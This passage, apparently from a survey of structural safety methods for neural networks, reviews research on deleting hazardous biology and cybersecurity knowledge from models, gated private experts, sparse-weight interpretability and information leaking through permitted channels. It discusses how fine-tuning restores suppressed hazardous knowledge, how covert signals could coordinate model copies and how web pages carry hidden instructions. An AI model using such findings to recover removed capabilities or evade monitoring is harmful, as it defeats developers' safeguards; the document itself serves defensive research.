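Because labels are rarely complete, Roland and colleagues hid them on half the training data in a test with models of 400 million weights. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled half as general text, so the core learned from any virology in that half. GRAM ran and updated the core and all the modules on it. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects, where lower means better removal, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99.

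The likely explanation is that labelled examples turn a module into a specialist early on. When an unlabelled virology paper arrives, the virology module already predicts it better than the other modules do, so further learning about the subject tends to accumulate there. The researchers call this absorption, but they have not tested the explanation directly. They also hid the labels without regard to content, whereas in practice an automatic classifier might consistently miss certain documents, such as forum posts that describe an experiment in everyday language. The module might then never learn to absorb them.

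Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more data for the larger ones. As the models grew, deleting virology left them further behind the baseline, and fine-tuning restored less of the difference, partly because the attacker's data stayed the same size while the training data grew. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The team trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion weights, so random variation between runs could affect those results more.

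The wider gap is also relative to a stronger baseline. Roland and colleagues point out in their plain-language account that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than the smaller ones. A developer who wants to keep a model's virology skill below a fixed level would therefore need a different measure. All these results concern text prediction, and Anthropic acknowledges that the tests did not cover practical tasks. It also says it has not used GRAM in any production model.

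### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to begin with an untrained network. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, present a method called REX that starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which hazardous and harmless knowledge are already mixed. They tested it on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, models with 128 or 256 experts per layer. For biology, the method works as follows:

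1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous biology text uses most often relative to general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals by multiplying them by 0.5 or, in Gemma 4, by 0.7.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text may change only the new experts, and general text may change only the original ones. Both may change the router. The router cannot choose the new experts for general text.
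3. Add a penalty to the training loss when the router sends hazardous text to the original experts or prefers the new experts for general text.
4. Delete the new experts, then use an unlearning method called RMU to suppress what remains in the rest of the model.

In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the learning rate for the new experts was zero, so they remained copies with a little added noise. The separation in those cases came from changes to the router and the original experts.

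Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. The cleaned Qwen3.5 model scored 80.8% on the biology questions with the new experts in place and 32.4% without them. This large drop depends on the cleanup. Before the cleanup, deleting the same experts reduced the score only from 81.8% to 62.9%, because much of the knowledge was also present elsewhere in the model.

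The table gives biology scores, in percent, at several stages. The last two columns show the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens with the life-science material removed.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted and cleaned | Then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
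| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the lower figures in the last column. These apply when the developer fine-tunes the model before release, with the new experts still attached to take in anything related to biology. Somebody who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the second-to-last column is the better guide to what fine-tuning by a user would do. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores in that column are almost the same as before the cleanup, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup and left only the effect of the deletion.

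That effect still has some value. When the researchers applied the same cleanup to the original models without deleting anything, fine-tuning brought the scores back to between 71.5% and 81.0%. A downloader who deliberately trained on virology papers would probably recover more than this fine-tuning did.

The results for cybersecurity were more stable. The original models scored 50.8% to 58.9%, and the cleaned models without the new experts scored 26.3% to 29.4%. Directly fine-tuning those cleaned models raised their scores to about 36%.

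As a control, Jin and colleagues removed eight random original experts per layer from Intern-S2 and repeated this five times. The biology score averaged 78.9%, close to the 79.4% with every expert present, whereas deleting the new experts reduced it to 64.3%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were about the same either way. However, the new experts received most of the routing weight on biology text, while eight random experts out of 256 would normally receive little. A stricter control would delete original experts that receive high routing weight on biology text.

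Deletion and cleanup for biology lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, by four to six points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decrease. In Intern-S2, accuracy in those subjects was 68.2%, compared with 85.8% after cleanup alone. Deletion could also affect more distant subjects, as when removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 reduced its score on school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%. When the developer fine-tuned the model before deleting the experts, the score was 69.9%.

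### Adding private experts to a finished model

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* takes the opposite approach, adding a new skill to a finished model and restricting access to it. The method freezes the whole public model and adds 16 private experts to each of two layers. Training on examples of tool use then changes only the private experts and the gate that chooses among them. In those two layers, authorised requests can use only private experts, and all other requests can use only public ones. The software blocks the wrong set before the router chooses, so the wording of a prompt can't change which set is blocked.

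An unauthorised user gets the original public model, which never trained on the private examples. If the permissions and the serving software work correctly, those examples cannot affect the answer. In 64 scenarios that included false claims of authority and malformed permissions, the software refused access 96 times, and no private expert ran during any refused request. A comparable adapter with a software gate made 1,225 calls to its supposedly disabled parts, about 0.04% of the number it made when access was on.

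The benefits of the private experts varied more. The table shows the share of tasks that a Qwen model completed correctly on two tests of tool use.

| Experts in use | Exact tool calls, 100 tasks | Correct use of tools, 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public experts | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| Private experts before training | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Private experts after training | 61.0% | 72.0% |
| Public experts with an adapter of the same size | 55.0% | 70.7% |

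The untrained private experts did worse than the public ones, so the gain came from the training rather than the extra structure. On the first test the gain was only five tasks, which is weak evidence. On a third test, which the researchers kept sealed until the end, the model solved 24 of 160 problems with the public experts and 23 with the private ones.

The paper also reports exact recovery, meaning only that switching access back on restored the same outputs. The paper does not claim that the public model lacks the restricted skill, and that model could already do about half the tasks. Private experts would not remove any of a hazardous skill that a model learned in pretraining. REX can reduce such a skill but leaves part of it behind, and only measurements support its separation.

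### Entangled skills and later training

Some of the losses in neighbouring biology subjects may come from overlap between the subjects rather than from the method, since vaccine research and attempts to make a virus more dangerous both depend on ordinary cell biology. Anthropic calls this the deeper open problem, because some hazardous skills may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Each GRAM module covers a subject, so deleting the virology module also removes help with vaccines. A company could leave the module on for a vetted laboratory, but it would still have to decide which laboratories to trust.

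After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and then train it further with feedback on its answers. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this later training would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation. Ordinary training conversations might include questions about infections, and if these update every weight, the core could learn from answers that the virology module helped to produce. The fine-tuning tests of Jin and colleagues give some reason for concern, because the biology scores after deletion were 8 to 25 points higher than before fine-tuning, even with the new experts attached to take in related knowledge.

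A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge or read it in a prompt. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether deletion would still be useful in that case. One reply argued that it would, because the user would have to supply a lot of virology text, and the company hosting the model could notice this and intervene. The company cannot do this when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

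## Experiments with sparse weights and sparse attention

Some researchers remove connections throughout a network, so that each unit takes input from only a few others. They mostly do this to make the model easier to understand or to reduce the compute it needs, but it also leaves fewer paths for an outsider to check. Deleting a module, by contrast, removes one subject and leaves the rest of the network as densely connected as before.

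### Training with most weights at zero

A feed-forward network consists of neurons, which each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on one number. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads every entry, or channel, of the vector at its position. A neuron in a model with 2,048 channels therefore has 2,048 input weights, so tracing a single behaviour through the network takes a lot of work.

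Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then lowered the share over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight at zero could return if a later update made it large enough. They also allowed only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero.

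The designer sets how many connections remain, and training determines which ones. Ordinary training would soon make the zero weights nonzero again, so a proof that relies on them is a certificate rather than a structural guarantee.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A circuit is a set of nodes (such as neurons and attention channels) and the nonzero weights between them. They gave every node a switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A switched-off node was held at its average value over the training text, not set to zero. They accepted a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

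Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted the training text equally well. As a second check, the researchers ablated only the circuit, and task performance fell sharply.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
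2. A later attention head finds the opening mark by the first neuron's value and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. These components can take part in other computations only through the remaining 32, which a person could inspect in an afternoon.

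A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold, so two opening brackets in 40 tokens produce the same average as one in 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Such lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This circuit is harder to isolate because its 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217.

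### Whether the circuit is what the model really uses

A small circuit that can do a task may not do it the way the whole model does. Holding the other nodes at their averages removes variation that is normally present in the full model. A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, gives each supposedly irrelevant node the value it had on some unrelated text, and swaps values that are equivalent under the explanation. If the explanation is right, neither change should matter.

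Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. An auditor therefore cannot treat a pruned circuit as a complete account of a behaviour, because on an unusual input the model may use a route that pruning left out of the circuit. The full list of the model's nonzero weights includes every such route, but it is far longer than the list for one circuit.

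### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. They could make circuits smaller and predictions better by widening the model without adding nonzero weights, since those weights could then go in more positions. But they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

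The larger drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as a dense model of comparable capability. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units do little useful work when the blocks are mostly scattered zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the other units are only about a sixteenth as fast. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way.

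One proposal is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. The two models' activations are trained to correspond through "bridges", small translators between the models at every layer. In one test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A similar test with line endings in Python had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. Bridges also don't remove any connections from the dense model, so at best they help an auditor guess where to look.

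### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but those weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable role across all the text a model was built for.

They set the weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model used those passages to propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each written as a small program. For one weight in the Python model, the winning rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

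Two checks then scored each rule. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight removed except where rule f applies. The first check is

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

The second, called the inverse, uses the same formula but keeps the weight only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75, the inverse was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes the rule "always", which would otherwise get a perfect score for every weight.

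The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of four models. The table's last column counts only weights whose rule kept working reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
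| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which Drori trained with the same architecture. Between these two, sparsity raised the share of explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The other two models differ in too many ways to show the effect of sparsity alone. Changing the language model moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

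Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights, which do all the computing, failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as explained, and so correctly conclude that the great majority of weights in a sparse model have an explanation. Better rules could raise the share of nonzero weights that pass, since the programs mostly used one or two neighbouring tokens and could not easily express a condition such as "inside an open string". A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

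### Readable neurons in ordinary networks

Sparse training is motivated by the belief that neurons in ordinary networks are too mixed to interpret. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. Researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Several studies from 2026 dispute how common this is.

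Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of ordinary models give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, the separate networks researchers usually train to untangle a model's activations. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Counted this way, about 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to have grown from one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape found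 in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for two unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

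The evidence is strongest for neurons that fire strongly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a model with 35 billion weights, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Telling them from random text is a fairly easy test, however, and a model could lose a rare skill with only a small rise in average loss.

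Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood. A readable neuron is also only one part of a large computation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

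These findings are compatible with the low scores of dense models in the study of single weights, because explaining a neuron is different from explaining a weight. A dense neuron adds up thousands of small contributions, so its function can be clear even if none of its weights has a noticeable effect alone. Consistent with this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that very few weights in their dense models had a large individual effect.

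If most neurons are already readable, it is hard to justify using a hundred times as much compute just to get readable neurons. Sparse training still offers a short and complete list of connections. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note by one of the method's developers, identifies its big advantage as guaranteed sparse interactions, with no accidental small weights between unrelated features. Ordinary networks may well lack this property even if their neurons are readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, through which the neurons communicate, but not in the neurons themselves. The case for sparse training therefore now rests mainly on its sparse connections, and it is strongest for small models in which someone needs to account for every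 connection.

Readable neurons are already somewhat useful for auditing large models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. This is consistent with the result in the previous section, where ordinary fine-tuning easily undid the cleanup of biology knowledge.

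### Local and factored attention

Engineers have a more practical reason to restrict attention. With full attention, every position computes a score for every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of scores. The model must also keep data about the whole text in memory while it writes. Three kinds of fixed pattern reduce this cost:

- Local attention uses the fixed blocks or sliding windows described earlier.
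- In factored attention, two cheaper steps replace one full one. For example, one step might read the latest 100 positions and the next every hundredth position before that. In a text of 10,000 tokens, each position then reads about 200 others instead of up to 10,000, and information from any earlier token can still arrive in two steps.
- In a hybrid, such as Gemma 3, most layers are local and a few have full attention.

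*Post-Boundary Bridge* (Yang, 2026) compared several local and hybrid attention patterns in 20-layer models with about 205 million weights. All the models trained on the same 4.1 billion tokens in the same order, with texts of about 8,000 tokens. The blocks and windows were 128 tokens long. Yang's own pattern, the bridge, uses blocks but also lets the first half of each block read the second half of the previous block.

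In the recall test in the table, the model picks which of four tokens appeared earlier in the text, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The last column follows from the reachability theorem.

| Attention pattern | Perplexity | Recall | Farthest earlier token that can have an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 21.52 | 69.8% | any |
| Blocks | 30.42 | 35.8% | 127 positions back |
| Sliding window | 23.31 | 54.3% | 2,540 positions back |
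| Blocks with bridges | 24.05 | 46.8% | 1,343 positions back |
| Sliding window, every fourth layer full | 21.29 | 76.5% | any |
| Blocks with bridges, every fourth layer full | 21.27 | 81.3% | any |

The score for plain blocks includes questions whose answer the model could see. When the answer was in an earlier block, the model scored exactly 25%. This follows from the theorem, because Yang asked each question four times, with a different token in the hidden position each time. A model that cannot see the token gives the same answer all four times and is right once.

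Both hybrids predicted text slightly better than full attention and were clearly better at recall. The bridged hybrid kept its advantage in a second training run, scoring 80.1% against 68.3%. In a mixture-of-experts model with 2 billion weights, the same hybrid beat full attention by 5 and 14 percentage points on two other retrieval tests. Average scores on six general language tests went up in one of the small runs and down in the other. These are small models with little training, so the size of the recall gain may not carry over to large ones.

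The savings grow with the length of the text. With 512,000 tokens, the 2-billion-weight hybrid processed its prompt 3.3 times as fast as the version with full attention, generated text 2.1 times as fast, and used 75% less memory to store earlier text. The sliding-window hybrid was about equally fast. But Yang measured speed on artificial inputs and tested quality only up to about 8,000 tokens, so the experiments do not establish how well the hybrids retrieve earlier information at the lengths where they save most.

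In the same comparison, every pattern that kept a structural limit predicted text worse than full attention. Perplexity was 8% higher for the sliding window and 41% higher for plain blocks. The hybrids avoided this loss because their full-attention layers let information flow from every earlier token, but this also removed any guarantee about distance. A security mask would harm prediction less than plain blocks do, because plain blocks cut the text every 128 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, while a mask that shields a payment from a web page cuts only between two documents.

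Other models choose which positions to read by comparing their contents. An outsider has even less basis for checking a guarantee about these models, because the reachability theorem holds only if the mask does not depend on the blocked text.

### What a verifier gains from sparsity

Exact zeros reduce a verifier's work because a path through a zero weight needs no further analysis. Compact proofs of accuracy also lose less tightness when fewer small weights remain. But having few connections does not by itself rule out any particular influence. If each unit reads from at most k units in the layer below, a unit n layers up can depend on at most kⁿ inputs. With k = 4 and 2,048 channels, 99.8% of the weights are zero, yet after six layers the limit is 4⁶ = 4,096, which is more than the number of channels and so excludes no inputs. The weight-sparse models also keep ordinary attention, which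 lets each position draw on all the text before it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A verifier can avoid relying on such understanding by tracing the nonzero weights of a sparse model and listing which inputs reach a given output. However, every input may reach that output, because training kept the largest weights regardless of what they connect.

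Where the zeros are matters far more than how many there are. A network made of two separate halves, each fully connected internally, has only half its weights at zero, but neither half can affect the other.

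## Experiments on what leaks through a permitted channel

A network split into two unconnected halves is easy to analyse but rarely useful. Once a designer connects the halves, the wiring shows where information can go but not what the signal means, as with the bypass in Rushby's encryption device. In a neural network, the signal can come to carry unintended information even if nobody makes a mistake or sabotages the network, because training favours any use of the connection that lowers the loss.

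### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied the problem closely in concept bottleneck models, classifiers that must reach their answer through a list of named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and others gave the design its name in 2020. A concept network g looks at a picture of a bird and estimates whether the wings are black, whether the beak is pointed, and so on. A label network h sees only these estimates and names the species:

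ĉ = g(x)  
ŷ = h(ĉ)

A person can then read the concepts as an explanation, or correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes. The architecture guarantees that two pictures with exactly the same ĉ get the same answer, whatever the weights are. But ĉ usually consists of probabilities, and a probability can carry far more information than a yes or a no.

Suppose a small collection of birds is half gulls and half terns, and all of them have pointed beaks. For the concept "pointed beak", the concept network gives 0.51 to each gull and 0.99 to each tern. Both values round to a correct "yes". The label network can still name every bird correctly by classifying those with values above 0.75 as terns. The explanation "a tern, because it has a pointed beak" would be misleading, since the gulls have pointed beaks too.

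Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this kind of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the true label, c is the list of yes-or-no concept values, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The formula compares the uncertainty of someone who knows only the yes-or-no values with that of someone who also sees the probabilities. For the gulls and terns, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so the leakage is 1 bit. If only 90% of terns got the high value and 10% of gulls got it too, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the leakage would be 0.53 bits.

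### The digit-parity experiment

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage happens even when the concept network is trained first, without any information about the labels. One early explanation had been that leakage comes from training the two networks together, which lets errors in predicting the label reshape the concept probabilities.

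The task was to judge whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test pictures had no 4s or 5s and equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which is no help in judging parity, so accuracy should have been 50%, but the label network reached 69%.

This happens because a classifier's probabilities depend on how far a picture lies from the boundary it has learned between "yes" and "no". With no 4s or 5s to learn from, the network could put every picture on the "no" side, but pictures closer to the boundary still got slightly higher probabilities. The two probabilities therefore roughly indicated where each picture lay in the dataset. They correlated strongly with the main direction in which the pictures varied, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

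*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports a version of the experiment with the concepts 3 and 4. Accuracy was 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% with yes-or-no values.

Training the networks together favors more leakage. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the label, and when they differ, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so a model using only those two facts can be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% because its values for the two named facts also carried information about the third.

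### The dispute over whether leakage is a flaw

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the leak to the training objective. The objective requires the part of the network assigned to a concept to contain enough information to predict that concept, but does not prevent it from containing more. A part that stored the whole image would satisfy the objective.

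Their remedy is a penalty that pulls each part towards a fixed target, such as 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. They also add random noise to the values, which blurs small differences. Coding gulls and terns as different values for "yes" then raises the loss.

The experiments measured leakage using selected features missing from the concept list. They calculated how much of the uncertainty about these features disappeared when a classifier could read the model's internal values as well as the true concepts. The table compares an ordinary concept model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

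| Pictures | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

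In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that reveal very little about it. The ordinary models' near-perfect scores therefore came mostly from leaked information. These models also leaked details that were useless for the task. On Shapes3D, their internal values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. On photographs, the penalty reduced leakage only slightly, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely remains difficult there.

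On Shapes3D, the weakest penalty reduced measured leakage to 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The leakage test covered the colours of the floor and walls, so it did not detect information about the shape. Two bits are enough to distinguish the four shapes. Low measured leakage for the tested features is therefore weak evidence that other features do not leak.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable, because real concept lists nearly always omit something that matters and a model without leaks is therefore bound to be inaccurate. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a leak-free model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same concepts and 500 extra unlabelled channels reached 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts about as well as the leak-free model did.

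The leaky model needed an additional training term, which penalises wrong labels when someone has set every concept to its true value. This trains the label network to use the concepts as well as the unlabelled channels, so that a person's corrections improve the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched those of the leak-free model. Two leak-free models with different random starting weights had only slightly more in common. Without the additional term, only two of the five matched.

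Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the extra information makes up for what the concept list lacks and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. This is a good response to the complaint that leaky models cannot be corrected. It doesn't help an outsider who wants to limit what affects the model's answer, because 500 unlabelled channels could carry anything in the picture, including a photographer's watermark that happens to appear with one species. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate safety concern but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general.

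### Yes-or-no concepts

The simplest fix is to round every probability to yes or no before the label network receives it. This erases the difference between 0.51 and 0.99 whatever the network's weights, and it brought the digit-parity result back to chance.

Rounding also removes real uncertainty about a concept, which can help predict the class. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one class and clear for the other. Accuracy fell from 99.7% with probabilities to 51.9% with rounded values. They recovered most of the loss by running the concept network repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded values. Accuracy rose to 95.2% on the artificial dataset and stayed at 50.2% on digit parity. However, the average is again a number between 0 and 1, so the information it carries still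 has to be measured.

With realistic concept lists, the loss from rounding can be modest. Almudévar and colleagues tested a model with rounded concepts in which each prediction could also draw on the earlier ones. It scored 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% on the birds, compared with 73.8% and 77.6% for the ordinary concept model. On MPI3D, where the concepts carry little information about the label, its score was only 24.2%.

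Yes-or-no concept values can reveal the label even when the concepts have nothing to do with it. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random plane a picture's pixel values fell on. The label network had to use these concepts to tell whether a digit was odd or even.

| Random questions | Accuracy with yes-or-no answers | Accuracy with probabilities |
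|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Each yes-or-no answer reveals a little about the picture, and a hundred reveal a good deal. The measure I(y; ĉ | c) does not detect this, because if every answer is correct, ĉ equals c and the measured leakage is zero. An auditor therefore has to examine the choice of concepts as well as their values.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed table that lists the concepts relevant to each class. The model picks the class whose listed concepts have the highest total probability. Its accuracy on the birds was 86.0%, compared with 86.4% for a classifier without concepts. The table stops a concept from supporting a class it isn't listed for, but the title's claim to eliminate leakage goes too far, because the model adds up probabilities that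 training adjusts to produce the right class. The network could still raise "pointed beak" from 0.51 to 0.99 for reasons unrelated to beaks.

### How much a channel can carry

The designer of a channel may not know how the sender will encode a message, but can still limit the message's size. If a message has n tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are Vⁿ possible messages, so it carries at most

log₂(Vⁿ) = n · log₂ V bits

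A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 1,661 bits, or 208 bytes. This limit holds for any encoding scheme and any network weights, so it is a structural guarantee. It assumes that software enforces the message length and that the receiver learns nothing from other sources, such as how long the message took to arrive.

Suppose a secret consists of B random bits and the message carries at most m. There are at most 2ᵐ different messages, and the receiver can make one best guess for each. Those guesses can be right for at most 2ᵐ of the 2ᴮ possible secrets, so

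probability of guessing the whole secret ≤ 2^(m − B)

A megabyte of random data contains eight million bits, so 100 tokens could not realistically convey it. The limit gives less protection to predictable data, which compresses well. At roughly one bit per letter, a classic estimate for English, the 1,661 bits available in 100 tokens could encode around 1,600 letters, several times as many as 100 ordinary tokens contain. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in 16 tokens.

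In 1973, Butler Lampson described what he called the confinement problem: a customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that the program could hide information in the bill for its services, since the owner has to see the bill. A charge of $100.01 instead of $100.00 could mean that the customer plans to buy a competitor. Shortening the bill limits how much the program can leak, but a single bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question agreed in advance.

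Small leaks also add up, as they did in CaMeL, so a useful limit has to cover everything the receiver ever gets. A signal can do harm without containing a secret. If two copies of a model had the same plan in their weights, one bit from one copy would be enough to start the plan in the other.

Capacity limits are most useful for ruling out bulk transfer of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, about as many as 4,000 tokens. This is part of the reason that measurements of opaque serial depth treat words as a bottleneck. But a capacity limit could not have prevented leakage in the concept models, because a concept list long enough to be useful also has room to encode the answer. Even 22 yes-or-no concepts can carry 22 bits, and identifying one of the 200 species in the bird collection takes fewer than eight.

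### Marking data with a rotation

When a model reads a web page, the page is the permitted channel, and it has plenty of room for hidden instructions. Designers who cannot limit how much text the model reads can still label that text to distinguish instructions the model should follow from data it should only process.

An ordinary model gives the word "delete" the same starting vector in a user's command as in a stranger's email. Special tokens around each part of the prompt indicate its role, and the model has to work out from context which role applies to each word. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the mark on every token instead. Their method splits the starting vector of each data token into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

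(a, b) → (−b, a)

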